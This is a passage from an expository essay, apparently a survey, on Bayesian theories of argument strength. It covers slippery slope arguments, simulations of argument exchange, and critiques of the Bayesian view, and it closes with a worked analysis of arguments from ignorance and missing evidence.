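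He also checked whether stronger slippery slope arguments change minds. Eighty students rated how much they favoured voluntary identity cards, did some unrelated tasks, and then read one of two arguments against the cards. One warned that compulsory cards would probably follow, with a £1,000 fine for not carrying them. The other warned of a milder scheme that the House of Lords would probably oppose. Support fell by 1.25 points on an eleven-point scale after the strong argument and by 0.25 after the weak one. The two arguments differed in both probability and harm, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

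### Where the slipperiness comes from

A slippery slope argument needs some process that leads people from the first step to the last. Corner's definition requires that allowing the first step will lead people to re-evaluate the last one. On this definition, an argument that legal cannabis will soften attitudes to hard drugs until cocaine is legal too is a slippery slope argument, while an argument that legal cannabis will cause more lung disease is an ordinary argument from consequences.

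His explanation is that categories have vague edges. When people put a new case in a category, they become more willing to include similar cases. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that Corner, Hahn and Oaksford ran to test this. Participants learned, for example, that a place called Scarathon had 224 species of large animals and qualified as an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. They then decided whether Sellenfeld, with 179 species, should qualify too.

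When the two cases were similar, people tended to include the new one in the category and rated slippery slope arguments linking the two cases as strong. When the cases were far apart, people left the new one out, though some changed their minds after hearing that a case in between had qualified.

This gives the listener a way to estimate the probability in the decision problem. Voluntary identity cards are much like compulsory ones, so accepting the first may well make the second look normal. Marriage between two men is nothing like marriage to a pet, so the warning that one leads to the other is weak, although campaigners in the United States have used it. But the explanation covers only slippery slopes that depend on changes in people's judgments. It would not apply if cannabis led users to heroin by putting them in touch with dealers, because no category would have to shift.

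### Joining the calculation to the rules of discussion

Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, thinks that the Bayesian and pragma-dialectical approaches are each incomplete without the other. He proposes that an analyst first use the rules of discussion to decide whether someone has committed a slippery slope fallacy. The relevant rule requires speakers to use argument schemes correctly, and a speaker breaks it by predicting a terrible consequence without giving any reason to expect it. The analyst then uses the probability and badness of the outcome to explain why some listeners find the argument persuasive.

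For the second step, Stancu prefers what the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans call soft Bayesianism. Strict Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus and that people should maximise expected utility. Soft Bayesians use probability as a convenient way to describe how people reason, and they expect biases and rules of thumb to interfere. Stancu argues that the strict version can account for the incremental harm in the cannabis argument but not the shift in attitudes that people fear from legal euthanasia.

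That objection looks weak, since a shift in attitudes is an event with a probability like any other, and the experiments on categories are about such shifts. His point that the calculus doesn't provide rules for how two people should conduct a discussion is stronger, and Hahn and Oaksford accept it.

His first step also has a drawback. By his test, the one-line argument about cannabis is a fallacy because the speaker gives no reason for the prediction. The one-line warning that voluntary identity cards will become compulsory is a fallacy too, though Corner thinks the prediction is extremely likely to come true because the cards would hardly improve security otherwise. Listeners often already know the missing reason. If the speaker does supply one, somebody still has to judge how strong it is.

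### What the Bayesians do not claim

Corner calls the Bayesian approach a "promising candidate" for a theory of informal argument strength, and notes that there are other mathematical theories of uncertain reasoning. One of them, Dempster-Shafer theory, lets a person assign part of her belief to no particular hypothesis. Corner ran four experiments that compared arguments about scientific topics with arguments about everyday ones. When people judged the two differently, it was usually because of a general factor, such as how reliable they thought the source was. He didn't conclude that there are no differences, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. He writes that the approach "may not be sufficient" for a full account of how people evaluate science.

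The Bayesian account is a norm for judging the strength of arguments, not a theory of persuasion. People may reject a strong argument, and they may accept a weak one because they like the speaker. The identity card experiment suggests that strength and persuasion can go together, but the account would still hold as a norm if they didn't.

### Many arguers at once

The experiments described so far give one listener one argument at a time, but in a public debate many people hear many arguments and choose which to pass on. Since 2023 Hahn and a group based mainly in Munich and London have studied such debates with NormAN (Normative Argument Exchange across Networks), a framework for computer simulations. The simulated people, called agents, pass each other reasons, whereas in most earlier simulations of how opinions spread, agents passed each other a single number for how strongly they held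 an opinion.

Each simulation starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, together with the probabilities that link them. In one simplified medical example, smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely, a recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and these diseases affect the patient's breathing or chest X-ray. The modeller picks a claim, such as "the patient has lung cancer", and makes it true or false. The program then draws the remaining facts at random, using the probabilities that follow from that choice. If 20% of lung cancer patients had bronchitis, a simulated patient with lung cancer would have a 20% chance of it.

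Each agent knows some of these facts, has an accurate copy of the network, and updates by Bayes' theorem. An agent makes an argument by telling a neighbour a fact, for example that the patient doesn't smoke. The force of a fact can depend on what the neighbour already knows, just as the wet street stopped being evidence of rain for a listener who knew that the lorry had come.

In *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models*, Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) put six agents in a ring and gave each a different fact about a patient. They compared four rules for choosing what to tell the two neighbours. When agents shared facts at random, everyone eventually learned all the facts and held the belief that the full evidence supports. This happened much faster if agents kept track of what they had already told each neighbour and heard from them.

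Under the other two rules, agents shared only evidence for the side they currently favoured, starting with the strongest. Some facts therefore never reached everyone, and the agents settled on different beliefs. Their beliefs differed more when they ignored what had already been said than when they looked for the best argument not yet made. Every simulated agent was honest and updated correctly, so the disagreements came entirely from facts that agents had not shared.

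This was a small demonstration on one network. The agents had an easier task than people do because they all accepted the same probabilities and did not have to judge whether their neighbours were reliable. Assaad and colleagues plan to give agents different models of the world, since a visit to Asia makes little sense as evidence of tuberculosis for a patient who lives there.

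## Objections to the Bayesian view and the replies

The agents in those simulations all had an accurate table of probabilities before they started talking, but people who argue about ghosts or footbridges do not. Critics have long raised this objection to the Bayesian account. Other objections would apply even if everyone knew the correct probabilities.

### Numbers that nobody has

Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis objected in 2004 that we often can't put a numerical value on a premise because we can't be that exact. Hahn and Oaksford reply that people use probabilities because they are uncertain, and don't need to know exactly how uncertain they are. Someone measuring a plank may not care whether it is 5.5 or 5.7 cm thick. Similarly, an arguer could give a range, or use only the values 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, running from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". Hahn and Oaksford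 also cite experiments in which people preferred to state probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

An arguer can find out how precise her inputs need to be by repeating the calculation with different values, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Suppose the listener in the first town, where nobody washes the streets, guesses that they are wet after between 2% and 10% of dry nights. With the other figures as before, the probability of rain lies between 0.80 and 0.95, so she can conclude that it rained without settling on a number. In the second town, a guess of 40% to 60% gives a probability between 0.40 and 0.50, so a listener there should stay unsure, and a better guess within that range wouldn't help her much.

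Using a range of probabilities works when a Bayesian can make at least a rough guess. If her range for how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were false runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the calculation can give almost any answer. She can fairly say that she has no basis for a conclusion, but then the calculation doesn't show how good the argument is.

Complete ignorance raises a further problem. An urn holds white balls and coloured balls, and half of the coloured ones are red and half blue. If we know nothing else, we might treat "white" and "coloured" as equally likely and give white a probability of 1/2, or treat white, red and blue as equally likely and give it 1/3. Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody can be neutral about everything at once, because an opinion on one question commits a person to opinions on others. They add that the choice often stops mattering as evidence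 accumulates. If both starting opinions are weakly held, thirty draws that include eighteen white balls bring the estimates to about 0.59 and 0.58. However, we cannot sample repeatedly to settle a question such as who killed Kennedy. The reply answers the complaint about precision, but an arbitrary starting point can still decide the answer when evidence is scarce.

### A fallacy for one listener and not for another

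Since the posterior depends on the prior, the same argument can convince one reasonable person but not another. The philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe gave the example of an argument that killing a living human being is always bad, that abortion kills a living human being, and that abortion is therefore bad. He thought this might be adequate proof for a listener who already believes that a fetus is a living human being, but inadequate for one who doesn't.

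Hahn and Oaksford accept this relativity and think a theory of argument needs it because audiences differ. They deny that it makes every judgment a matter of taste, since people with different priors can still agree on the likelihood ratio, as the two patients did about the doctor. Ennis had the opposite worry, that subjective probabilities eliminate disagreement. Two people who assign a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 can agree that each has reported her own opinion correctly, but each can still try to change the other's mind.

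The shared ratio answers the charge of relativity when listeners differ only about the conclusion. But Ikuenobe's listeners differ about a premise, so they have no reason to agree on the argument's force. If his sympathetic listener already believes both premises and her beliefs are coherent, she already believes the conclusion, and the argument can't move her. It could help only someone who believed both premises but had never put them together.

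Many people don't see what their own beliefs imply, and much of arguing consists in showing them. Pollock made a version of this point about mathematics. Necessary truths have a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent person would have been certain of Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Hahn and Oaksford hold that a rational person is committed to the consequences of her beliefs whether or not she has thought of them. That is a reasonable ideal, but it implies that a proof has no value to an ideal reasoner, and it provides no way to measure a proof's value to anyone else.

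### Support without a change of belief

On the Bayesian account, a strong argument should change a listener's beliefs a lot. Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, objects that strength seems to belong to the argument itself rather than to a change in belief. A logician can explain why a valid argument preserves truth by its structure and the meanings of words like "if" and "not", without mentioning a listener. "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" is as strong as an argument can be in that respect, but it is useless for persuading anyone. Tod concludes that strength has several dimensions, and that logic captures one while Bayesian measures capture persuasiveness.

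The objection is strongest when the listener already knows the premise. Suppose she looked out this morning, saw the wet street and concluded that it had rained. A neighbour now offers the wet street as a reason. Her belief doesn't change, yet the wet street is as good a reason as it was this morning. If force were the actual change in her belief, the reason would have none. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem if she calculates it from what she would have expected before she looked, which gives 0.95/0.05 = 19 as before. But the ratio doesn't depend on the neighbour's sentence alone, because in the other town the same sentence has a ratio of 1.9. Tod is right that support differs from belief change, but support still depends on what people know about the world.

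The argumentation theorist Lumer proposes another measure, the degree to which a justification excludes possible errors. He expresses it as the certainty a rational person would have in the thesis, so it is closer to the posterior probability than to the force of the argument.

Tod also attacks a measure that Stephan Hartmann and Borut Trpin proposed in 2023. They call an argument strong if its premises cohere with the conclusion better than the negated premises do. Tod's counterexample is "Pia is bored; Pia is not sad; so Pia has a feeling." Negating both premises gives "Pia is not bored; Pia is sad", which supports the conclusion just as firmly, since boredom and sadness are both feelings. Because their measure compares the two pairs of premises, it can't rate both arguments as strong. The likelihood ratio can, because neither pair of premises could be true if Pia had no feelings, which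 makes the ratio infinite for both.

Informal logicians have their own account of support. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed in 1977 that the premises of a good argument, which they call a cogent one, must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, translate these conditions into probabilities, with R for the reason and C for the claim:

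- R is relevant if P(C|R) > P(C), so that learning it makes the claim more probable.
- R is sufficient if P(C|R) ≥ t > P(C), where t is the probability at which the listener would accept the claim. It might be just over 0.5 in casual conversation and much higher in a criminal trial.
- R is acceptable if the listener gives it a probability at or above another threshold.

Godden and Zenker agree with Hahn and Oaksford that an argument's quality depends on its content, through P(R|C) and P(R|¬C). Unlike Hahn and Oaksford, they keep thresholds for turning a degree of support into a verdict. They also prefer to speak of commitments rather than beliefs, and interpret the probabilities as a measure of how ready a person is to retract a commitment. They express an argument's force as the posterior minus the prior rather than as the likelihood ratio.

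Godden and Zenker's most useful result is a warning against ignoring reasons that don't individually push a claim past a threshold. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.17 and a listener hears four independent reasons for it in turn. Each would turn up 25% of the time if the claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of only 1.67. Updating on all four raises her probability for the claim to 0.25, 0.36, just under 0.5 and finally 0.61. If she ignored every reason that didn't get the claim past 0.5 by itself, her probability would stay at 0.17. An informal logician could collect the four reasons and judge them together, but Godden and Zenker point out that the logician's other beliefs might go out of date in the meantime.

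They say the same of premises that a listener only partly accepts. A rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey covers this case:

new P(C) = P(C|R) × new P(R) + P(C|¬R) × new P(¬R)

Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the reason is true and 0.2 if it is false. When the listener's confidence in the reason rises from 0.2 to 0.6, her confidence in the claim should rise from 0.34 to 0.62. If she disregarded premises below 0.85, she would not change her mind at all. (Godden and Zenker's own illustrations of this point use impossible numbers. In one of them the reason has a probability of 0.2, but the reason and the claim together have a probability of 0.24.)

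Godden and Zenker's definition of sufficiency raises the problem with belief change again, because it requires the claim to start below the threshold. Suppose one drug trial has raised a listener's credence in a claim to 0.8, and she accepts claims at 0.75. A second, equally good trial can't be a sufficient reason for her, since she has already accepted the claim. Godden and Zenker intend this, because they are asking whether the reason itself makes the claim acceptable. The likelihood ratio measures how good each trial is, and it is the same for both.

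### What a valid argument is worth

Boongaling (2016), in *On the prospect of an experimental account of argumentation*, imagines someone who argues that a student will cheat in the final exams because the student cheated in earlier terms. This argument is reasonable but invalid, as is inferring that somebody is in a car because its engine is running. If invalid arguments can be good, and valid ones with doubtful premises can be poor, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about validity.

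Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, try to explain in Bayesian terms why logical validity is valuable. To do so, they need a way to handle "if … then" premises, which many valid arguments contain and which Bayesians find hard to update on. One approach, from elementary logic, treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. Eva and Hartmann give an example where this goes wrong. Gold lies in one of four regions, the south-west, south-east, north-west or north-east, each with a probability of 1/4. We then learn that there is a probability of 1/2 that if the gold is in the west, it is in the south-west. We knew that already, so nothing should change. But on this approach the "if … then" statement had a probability of 3/4, because it is false only if the gold is in the north-west. Lowering it to 1/2 would raise the probability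 of the north-west to 1/2 and cut that of each other region to 1/6.

They propose that learning "if A then B" should set a constraint on the listener's new probabilities, P′(B|A) = 1 if she trusts the source completely. Many sets of probabilities will satisfy the constraint, and she should adopt the one closest to her old set. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P′(s) × log [ P′(s) / P(s) ]

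which adds up a term for each possible state s of the world and equals zero only if nothing has changed.

The argument "If the trial was sound, the drug is safe; the trial was sound; so the drug is safe" has the form called modus ponens. Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 0.4 that the trial was sound. She thinks the drug has a 0.7 probability of being safe if the trial was sound and 0.3 if it wasn't, so her overall probability that the drug is safe is 0.46. She then becomes certain of the "if … then" premise, and new evidence raises her confidence that the trial was sound to 0.8.

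| State of the world | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trial, safe drug | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Sound trial, unsafe drug | 0.12 | 0 |
| Unsound trial, safe drug | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Unsound trial, unsafe drug | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The two premises fix the first two rows, which leaves 0.20 to divide between the last two. The smallest change keeps the old proportion of 3 to 7 and has a divergence of 0.62 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.64 for an even split. The probability that the drug is safe is now 0.86.

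Eva and Hartmann prove that, in an argument of this form, a listener who is certain of the "if … then" premise becomes more confident that the drug is safe whenever she becomes more confident that the trial was sound. Invalid forms lack this guarantee. Consider "If the trial was sound, the drug is safe; the trial was not sound; so the drug is not safe." Suppose the same listener learns the "if … then" premise and her confidence that the trial was unsound rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.65. Her confidence that the drug is unsafe then falls from 0.54 to 0.46, even though she has become more confident in both premises.

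This gives valid arguments an advantage, but a smaller one than it first seems, because some invalid arguments also never lower the probability of their conclusions. For instance, evidence for "A or B" always raises the probability of A, because A implies "A or B". The same holds when a scientist argues for a theory by confirming what it implies. Eva and Hartmann conjecture that only valid arguments and arguments of this kind have this guarantee, but they haven't proved it for arguments with "if … then" premises.

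The guarantee also fails when the premise "if A then B" is uncertain. Suppose a listener gives A a probability of 0.1, and gives B a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.9 if A is false. Her overall probability for B is 0.83. If she then becomes certain of A, and new evidence raises P(B|A) to 0.5, her probability for B falls to 0.5, even though she has gained evidence for both premises of a valid argument.

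Minimal distance matters less for these results than one might expect. When the listener is certain of the "if … then" premise, the logician's reading gives the same verdicts on which forms can backfire. The new method is needed for uncertain "if … then" premises, where the guarantee is weakest.

In 2016, Henrik Singmann and colleagues tested Bayesian models against a different model, using experiments on how people accept inferences. In their model, people respond partly to an argument's form and partly to what they know about its content. It fitted the data better, scoring 0.86 against about 0.8 for the Bayesian models, where 1 is a perfect fit. Eva and Hartmann reply that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is one of a family of measures a Bayesian model could use, and another might fit better. That is possible, but critics of Bayesian psychology have objected to this kind of reply.

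### Choosing the numbers afterwards

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love warned of "Bayesian fundamentalism", in which researchers build models without measuring how the mind works or what environment people face. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", arguing that a researcher who is free to choose priors, likelihoods and utilities can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

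The objection that a Bayesian model can be made to fit any answer is correct for a single judgment. If a participant starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.7, a likelihood ratio of 2.3 fits her answer, and if she ends at 0.9, a ratio of 9 does. Several judgments are harder to fit. A participant who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 after one drug trial should reach 0.94 after a second, equally strong and independent trial. If she stops at 0.85, the model has failed, unless the researcher then decides that she didn't think the trials were independent.

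Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, replies that the critics' objection is misdirected, because probability theory is a language in which people can write constrained models or loose ones. John Anderson's model of how people sort unlabelled objects into groups has an adjustable number that governs how readily it starts a new group, and its predictions vary dramatically with that number. But once a researcher fixes the number, the predictions are definite, so Hahn calls such a model flexible rather than vague. The model was also open to refutation, since other models did better when Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues compared them with it.

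Other Bayesian models have no adjustable numbers. In a study by Adam Harris and Hahn, participants took the role of the police and used reports from unreliable witnesses to judge where a body was likely to be. The task fixed the prior probabilities, so the researchers had nothing to choose. In the 1960s psychologists did much the same by telling participants what was in bags of coloured poker chips and then drawing chips from them. The studies of argument described earlier that ask participants for their own probabilities also remove the freedom that Bowers and Davis objected to.

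Hahn's reply defends the theorem, but each application of it needs its own justification. Hahn and Oaksford attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to people's low prior for ghosts and our poor ability to detect them. Those assumptions are sensible, but nobody measured the probabilities before judging the argument weak, and a theorist who already thinks an argument is bad can usually find probabilities to match. Such an explanation is more convincing when somebody can check the probabilities separately, for instance by looking up the detection rate of a drug trial or the lorry's timetable.

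### Whether the study of reasoning needs a norm

In 2011, Elqayam and Evans objected more broadly to "normativism", their name for the idea that human thinking reflects a system of norms, such as logic or probability theory, and that researchers should measure and judge thinking against that system. In their view, researchers who accept this idea are tempted to infer how people ought to think from how they do, or the reverse. They also thought psychologists could drop the norms, because a purely descriptive account of what a mental process computes would do everything useful that a norm does.

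Hahn and Oaksford defend norms with an analogy to a cash register. A full explanation of the machine includes its circuits, the procedure it follows, and the fact that it adds up prices as part of a sale. An engineer who had never heard of addition couldn't explain why the circuits are arranged as they are. Elqayam and Evans could accept all of this, since "it adds up prices" is itself a description. The engineer needs a norm to call the register broken when it charges £9 for two £5 items.

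Hahn concedes part of the critics' case. People sort objects into groups for many purposes, so someone who departs from Anderson's model hasn't made a mistake. But estimating how likely it is that a body lies in a certain area is a problem of inference, and some answers are wrong. Hahn also thinks the Bayesian norm has helped the science. Before Oaksford and Chater, the psychology of logical reasoning was largely a collection of named effects, and afterwards even their rivals began making detailed numerical predictions.

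So the objection counts against treating Bayes' theorem as the standard for every kind of thinking, but much less against a theory of fallacies, because calling an argument a fallacy is already a judgment about how people should reason. A researcher without norms could report that 30% of readers accept the ghost argument, but could not say that they shouldn't.

### What the fault is, if strength is a matter of degree

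A textbook author might object that good appeals to authority don't challenge the traditional list of fallacies, because the list includes only bad ones. Nobody thought that believing a competent doctor was a fallacy. But the author then has to explain what separates the bad appeals from the good.

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, think that any definition of a fallacy runs into what they call the fallacy fork. If the definition is strict, for instance the claim that whatever an authority says must be true, almost nobody commits the fallacy. If it is loose enough to fit what people really say, it also fits good arguments and can't be used to tell good arguments from bad ones. They found Hahn and Oaksford's work while preparing their paper for publication and thought it supported many of their points.

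Boudry supports the claim that fallacies are rare mainly with the examples that teachers use. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, he notes that a popular educational video on fallacies, with millions of views, consists entirely of invented arguments, and that even Carl Sagan illustrated his well-known list with hypothetical ones. This is suggestive, but authors also invent examples because they are short and clear, so it doesn't show how often people commit fallacies. Boudry (2018) reports in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”* that sceptics who spend their time debating pseudoscience told him they meet fallacies constantly, but neither side had a count.

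*The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, says that there is almost always a continuum between strong and weak arguments, which any Bayesian would accept. If so, an argument can't be fallacious just because it is weak. A patient who says "my neighbour's rash looked like this and it was harmless, so mine is a little more likely to be harmless" has offered poor evidence but claimed very little for it. The neurologist Steven Novella, on his blog The NESS (2017), accepted that the fork exists but not that we should give up the idea of a fallacy. For him, the mistake is to say that the conclusion must be true or that the pattern always holds.

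A Bayesian can say more generally that a person who commits a fallacy gives evidence more weight than its likelihood ratio allows, and can calculate how much more. If the worried patient raises her probability from 0.2 to 0.9 on the doctor's word, her odds go from 0.25 to 9, so she has treated a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 36. "God exists, because God exists" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's belief.

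This answer avoids the fork because it applies to real arguments and still separates good reasoning from bad. But it gives up part of the traditional idea of a fallacy. The fault now lies with the person who draws the conclusion or the speaker who overstates it, so the same sentence can be fallacious from one speaker and not from another. Hinton and Wagemans take a similar view when they apply fallacy names to defects rather than to types of argument, and their questions also cover faults of wording and relevance that a ratio doesn't describe.

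Giving evidence too little weight is just as much an error, but the traditional list has no name for it. A critic who dismissed each of Godden and Zenker's four weak reasons as a fallacy would leave the probability of the conclusion at 0.17 when the evidence supports 0.61. People who have learned the list may be especially prone to this error, because a name such as "appeal to authority" makes it easy to dismiss an argument without asking how good the authority is.

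The traditional list of fallacies might still be worth teaching if it named the arguments that people most often overrate. Hahn describes these fallacies as traps for unwary reasoners, but experiments would have to test whether people fall for them more than for other weak arguments. If people already give the fallacies about the right weight, that would support the Bayesian account as psychology. It would also mean that the fallacies are not especially dangerous traps, which would strengthen Boudry's case for dropping the names.

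## Whether missing evidence supports a conclusion

The argument from ignorance was the first fallacy that Oaksford and Hahn analysed in Bayesian terms. Such an argument is better the less likely the evidence would be to be missing if the conclusion were false. This is why it is reasonable to argue that a drug is safe because trials found no toxic effects, but not that ghosts exist because no one has proved they don't.

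### What a clean trial is worth

Let T be the claim that a drug is toxic, and let e be a trial's report of a toxic effect. Two numbers describe how good the trial is:

- Sensitivity, P(e|T), is the probability that the trial reports a toxic effect if the drug is toxic.
- Selectivity, P(¬e|¬T), is the probability that it reports none if the drug is not toxic. Doctors usually call this specificity.

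Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior for the positive argument ("toxic, because a trial found a toxic effect") and for the negative one ("not toxic, because the trial found none"):

P(T|e) = P(e|T) × P(T) / [ P(e|T) × P(T) + P(e|¬T) × P(¬T) ]

P(¬T|¬e) = P(¬e|¬T) × P(¬T) / [ P(¬e|¬T) × P(¬T) + P(¬e|T) × P(T) ]

Suppose the prior probability that a drug is toxic is 0.5, and a trial detects toxicity with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a selectivity of 0.9. The trial then misses 30% of toxic drugs and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. If it finds a toxic effect, the probability that the drug is toxic rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875. If it finds none, the probability that the drug is harmless rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The negative argument is weaker than the positive one, but it still supports its conclusion.

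To find when the positive argument leads to the higher posterior, write n for sensitivity, l for selectivity and h for the prior probability of toxicity. The posterior odds are nh / [(1 − l)(1 − h)] for the positive argument and l(1 − h) / [(1 − n)h] for the negative one. The positive odds are larger when

h²(n − n²) > (1 − h)²(l − l²)

which is the condition that Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use. At a prior of 0.5 it holds whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn argued that many clinical and psychological tests are like this, which would explain why positive evidence usually seems better.

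The condition compares posteriors, so changing the prior can reverse which argument it ranks higher. If only one drug in ten is toxic, the same trial's positive report gives a 0.44 probability that the drug is toxic, while a clean result gives a 0.96 probability that it is not. But the listener already thought it 0.9 probable that the drug was not toxic before she heard about the clean result. The likelihood ratios are still 7 for the positive report and 3 for the clean one, so the positive argument has more force whatever the prior.

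Sensitivity also depends on how hard people looked. Suppose that a drug, if it causes a particular side effect, does so in one patient in a hundred, and that the side effect never occurs without the drug. If the drug does cause it, a trial of 20 patients still has an 82% chance of finding no case, so finding none gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of safety. With 300 patients, the chance of finding no case falls to about 5%, and the ratio rises to 20.

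### Why the ghost argument is weak

If the prior probability that ghosts exist is 0.01, the lack of a disproof raises it only to about 0.0102. If ghosts exist, nobody can have proven that they don't, so the lack of a disproof is certain. If they don't exist, it is still very likely, say 0.98, because a disproof would require searches that we trust to find any ghost. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

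Of the two causes that Hahn and Oaksford name, the low prior explains why the conclusion remains incredible, and our poor ability to detect ghosts explains why the argument is bad. Even a listener who started with a prior of 0.5 would reach a posterior of only 0.505.

*Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a conference paper on rival theories of this fallacy, presents a puzzle about a similar argument, "It has never been proven that God does not exist, so God exists." The argument "It has never been proven that God exists, so God does not exist" has the same logical form but the opposite conclusion, so a test based only on logical form must accept both or reject both.

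Probabilities can distinguish between arguments of the same form, such as "nobody has proven that ghosts exist, so they don't" and "nobody has proven that ghosts don't exist, so they do". There might be a 0.3 chance that somebody would have proven by now that ghosts exist if they did, and no chance if they didn't. The lack of proof then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7 = 1.43 against ghosts, which makes it stronger evidence than the lack of a disproof is in their favour. It would still change little for someone who was already 99% sure that there are no ghosts, and a believer who thinks that ghosts hide from investigators would give it a ratio near 1.

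### How complete the record is

Walton's example of a good argument from ignorance concerns the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle. A passenger who can't find Hatfield among the stops on the timetable concludes that the train doesn't stop there. The argument works because the timetable has epistemic closure, meaning that it lists every stop. Some computer programs likewise assume that a database is complete and treat whatever they can't prove from it as false.

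Few records are that complete, and a record may also contain explicit denials. Hahn and her colleagues therefore allow three results when someone looks up a claim C: a report for it (e), a report against it (¬e), or no report at all (n). The three probabilities add up to 1, so

P(n|C) = 1 − [ P(e|C) + P(¬e|C) ]

and likewise if C is false. Silence counts against the claim when P(n|C) is smaller than P(n|¬C). In the table, with invented numbers, the timetable lists 99% of stops, while an archive of newspapers seldom mentions a secret treaty whether or not one exists. The listener starts at 0.5 each time.

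| Claim and record | No report if true | No report if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train stops at Hatfield, timetable | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Secret treaty exists, newspaper archive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Closure can also support a positive conclusion. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, someone asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If Smith is coming, that answer is certainly true. If he isn't, it is true only if he hasn't replied yet. If we take the organiser's words literally and let r be the chance that Smith has replied, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r). From a prior of 0.5, the probability that Smith is coming stays at 0.5 if nobody has replied, and rises to 0.67 if half the staff have, 0.91 if nine in ten have, and 1 if everyone has.

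Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that a complete record involves no ignorance. Someone who finds that Poland isn't on a full list of World Cup winners knows everything relevant and deduces that Poland has never won. Hinton also disputes Oaksford and Hahn's claim that complete records are rare, citing class attendance lists and football line-ups. He is right about the lists, but a Bayesian doesn't need to decide where ignorance begins. Completeness is a matter of degree, and the same formula applies to an attendance list whether or not a student forgot to sign it.

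Hinton's own test is whether reliable evidence for the claim is really unavailable, and whether we could reasonably expect to have it if the claim were true. The second question is about sensitivity, and he offers no method for settling it because he thinks no scheme can decide individual cases. A bigger difference from the Bayesian test is that his leaves out the prior. Suppose a man is 99% sure that his keys are in the house, and a search that would find them nine times in ten turns up nothing. It was reasonable to expect to find them, but they are still 91% likely to be there. Hinton could reply that whatever made the man so sure is itself evidence, so the argument that the keys are elsewhere fails the first part of his test. That gives the right verdict, but the man still has to weigh the earlier evidence against the failed search.

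### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2002 when he spoke about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that it is false for anyone who has searched for real evidence and was not already certain. If finding E would support a claim, then finding E is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The probability of not finding E is 1 minus the probability of finding it, so not finding E is less probable when the claim is true and therefore counts against it. For example, if bear tracks in the snow are evidence that a bear came, unmarked snow is evidence that none did.

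The proof shows which way missing evidence should shift belief, but not by how much. If astronomers have searched so little of the sky that they had only a one in a thousand chance of detecting intelligent life if it existed, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.999. Sagan could fairly say that this doesn't show we are alone. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence also holds in deductive logic, because a failed search never logically guarantees absence. It also holds as a warning to doctors who read "no significant difference" in a small trial as "no difference".

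Stephens identifies two cases in which missing evidence supports no conclusion. In one, a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, so the snow will be unmarked whether or not a bear came. In the other, nobody looked, as with the drug that had not been tested in any trials.

Often the listener doesn't know whether anyone looked. Suppose the listener in the drug example allows an even chance that nobody ran a trial, and thinks that this had nothing to do with whether the drug is toxic. With the same figures for a proper trial as before, a clean record has a probability of 0.95 if the drug is safe and 0.6 if it is toxic. The ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.6, and from a prior of 0.5 she should move to 0.61 and not 0.82. (A manufacturer that skips trials because it fears the results makes its silence worth less still.)

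People need the same knowledge about their own senses. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, imagines a shopper who can't smell any durian, a pungent fruit, and infers that the shop has none. To make sure, the shopper sniffs a mandarin. Smelling it shows that the shopper's nose works, though it is no evidence about whether the shop has durians. If the shopper was 80% sure of their nose beforehand, and a working nose detects durians 95% of the time, then smelling no durian was about 4 times as likely in a shop without durians as in a shop with them. After the mandarin test, it is 20 times as likely.

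In experiments, people trying to spot faint images are slower and less confident when they decide that nothing is there than when they decide that something is, even when they are right. Mazor reports that this gap shrinks or reverses when experimenters hide the images by overloading people's attention. One explanation is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed but not when an image is too faint, so only the attention experiments let them judge whether they would have missed an image.

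### Who has to prove what

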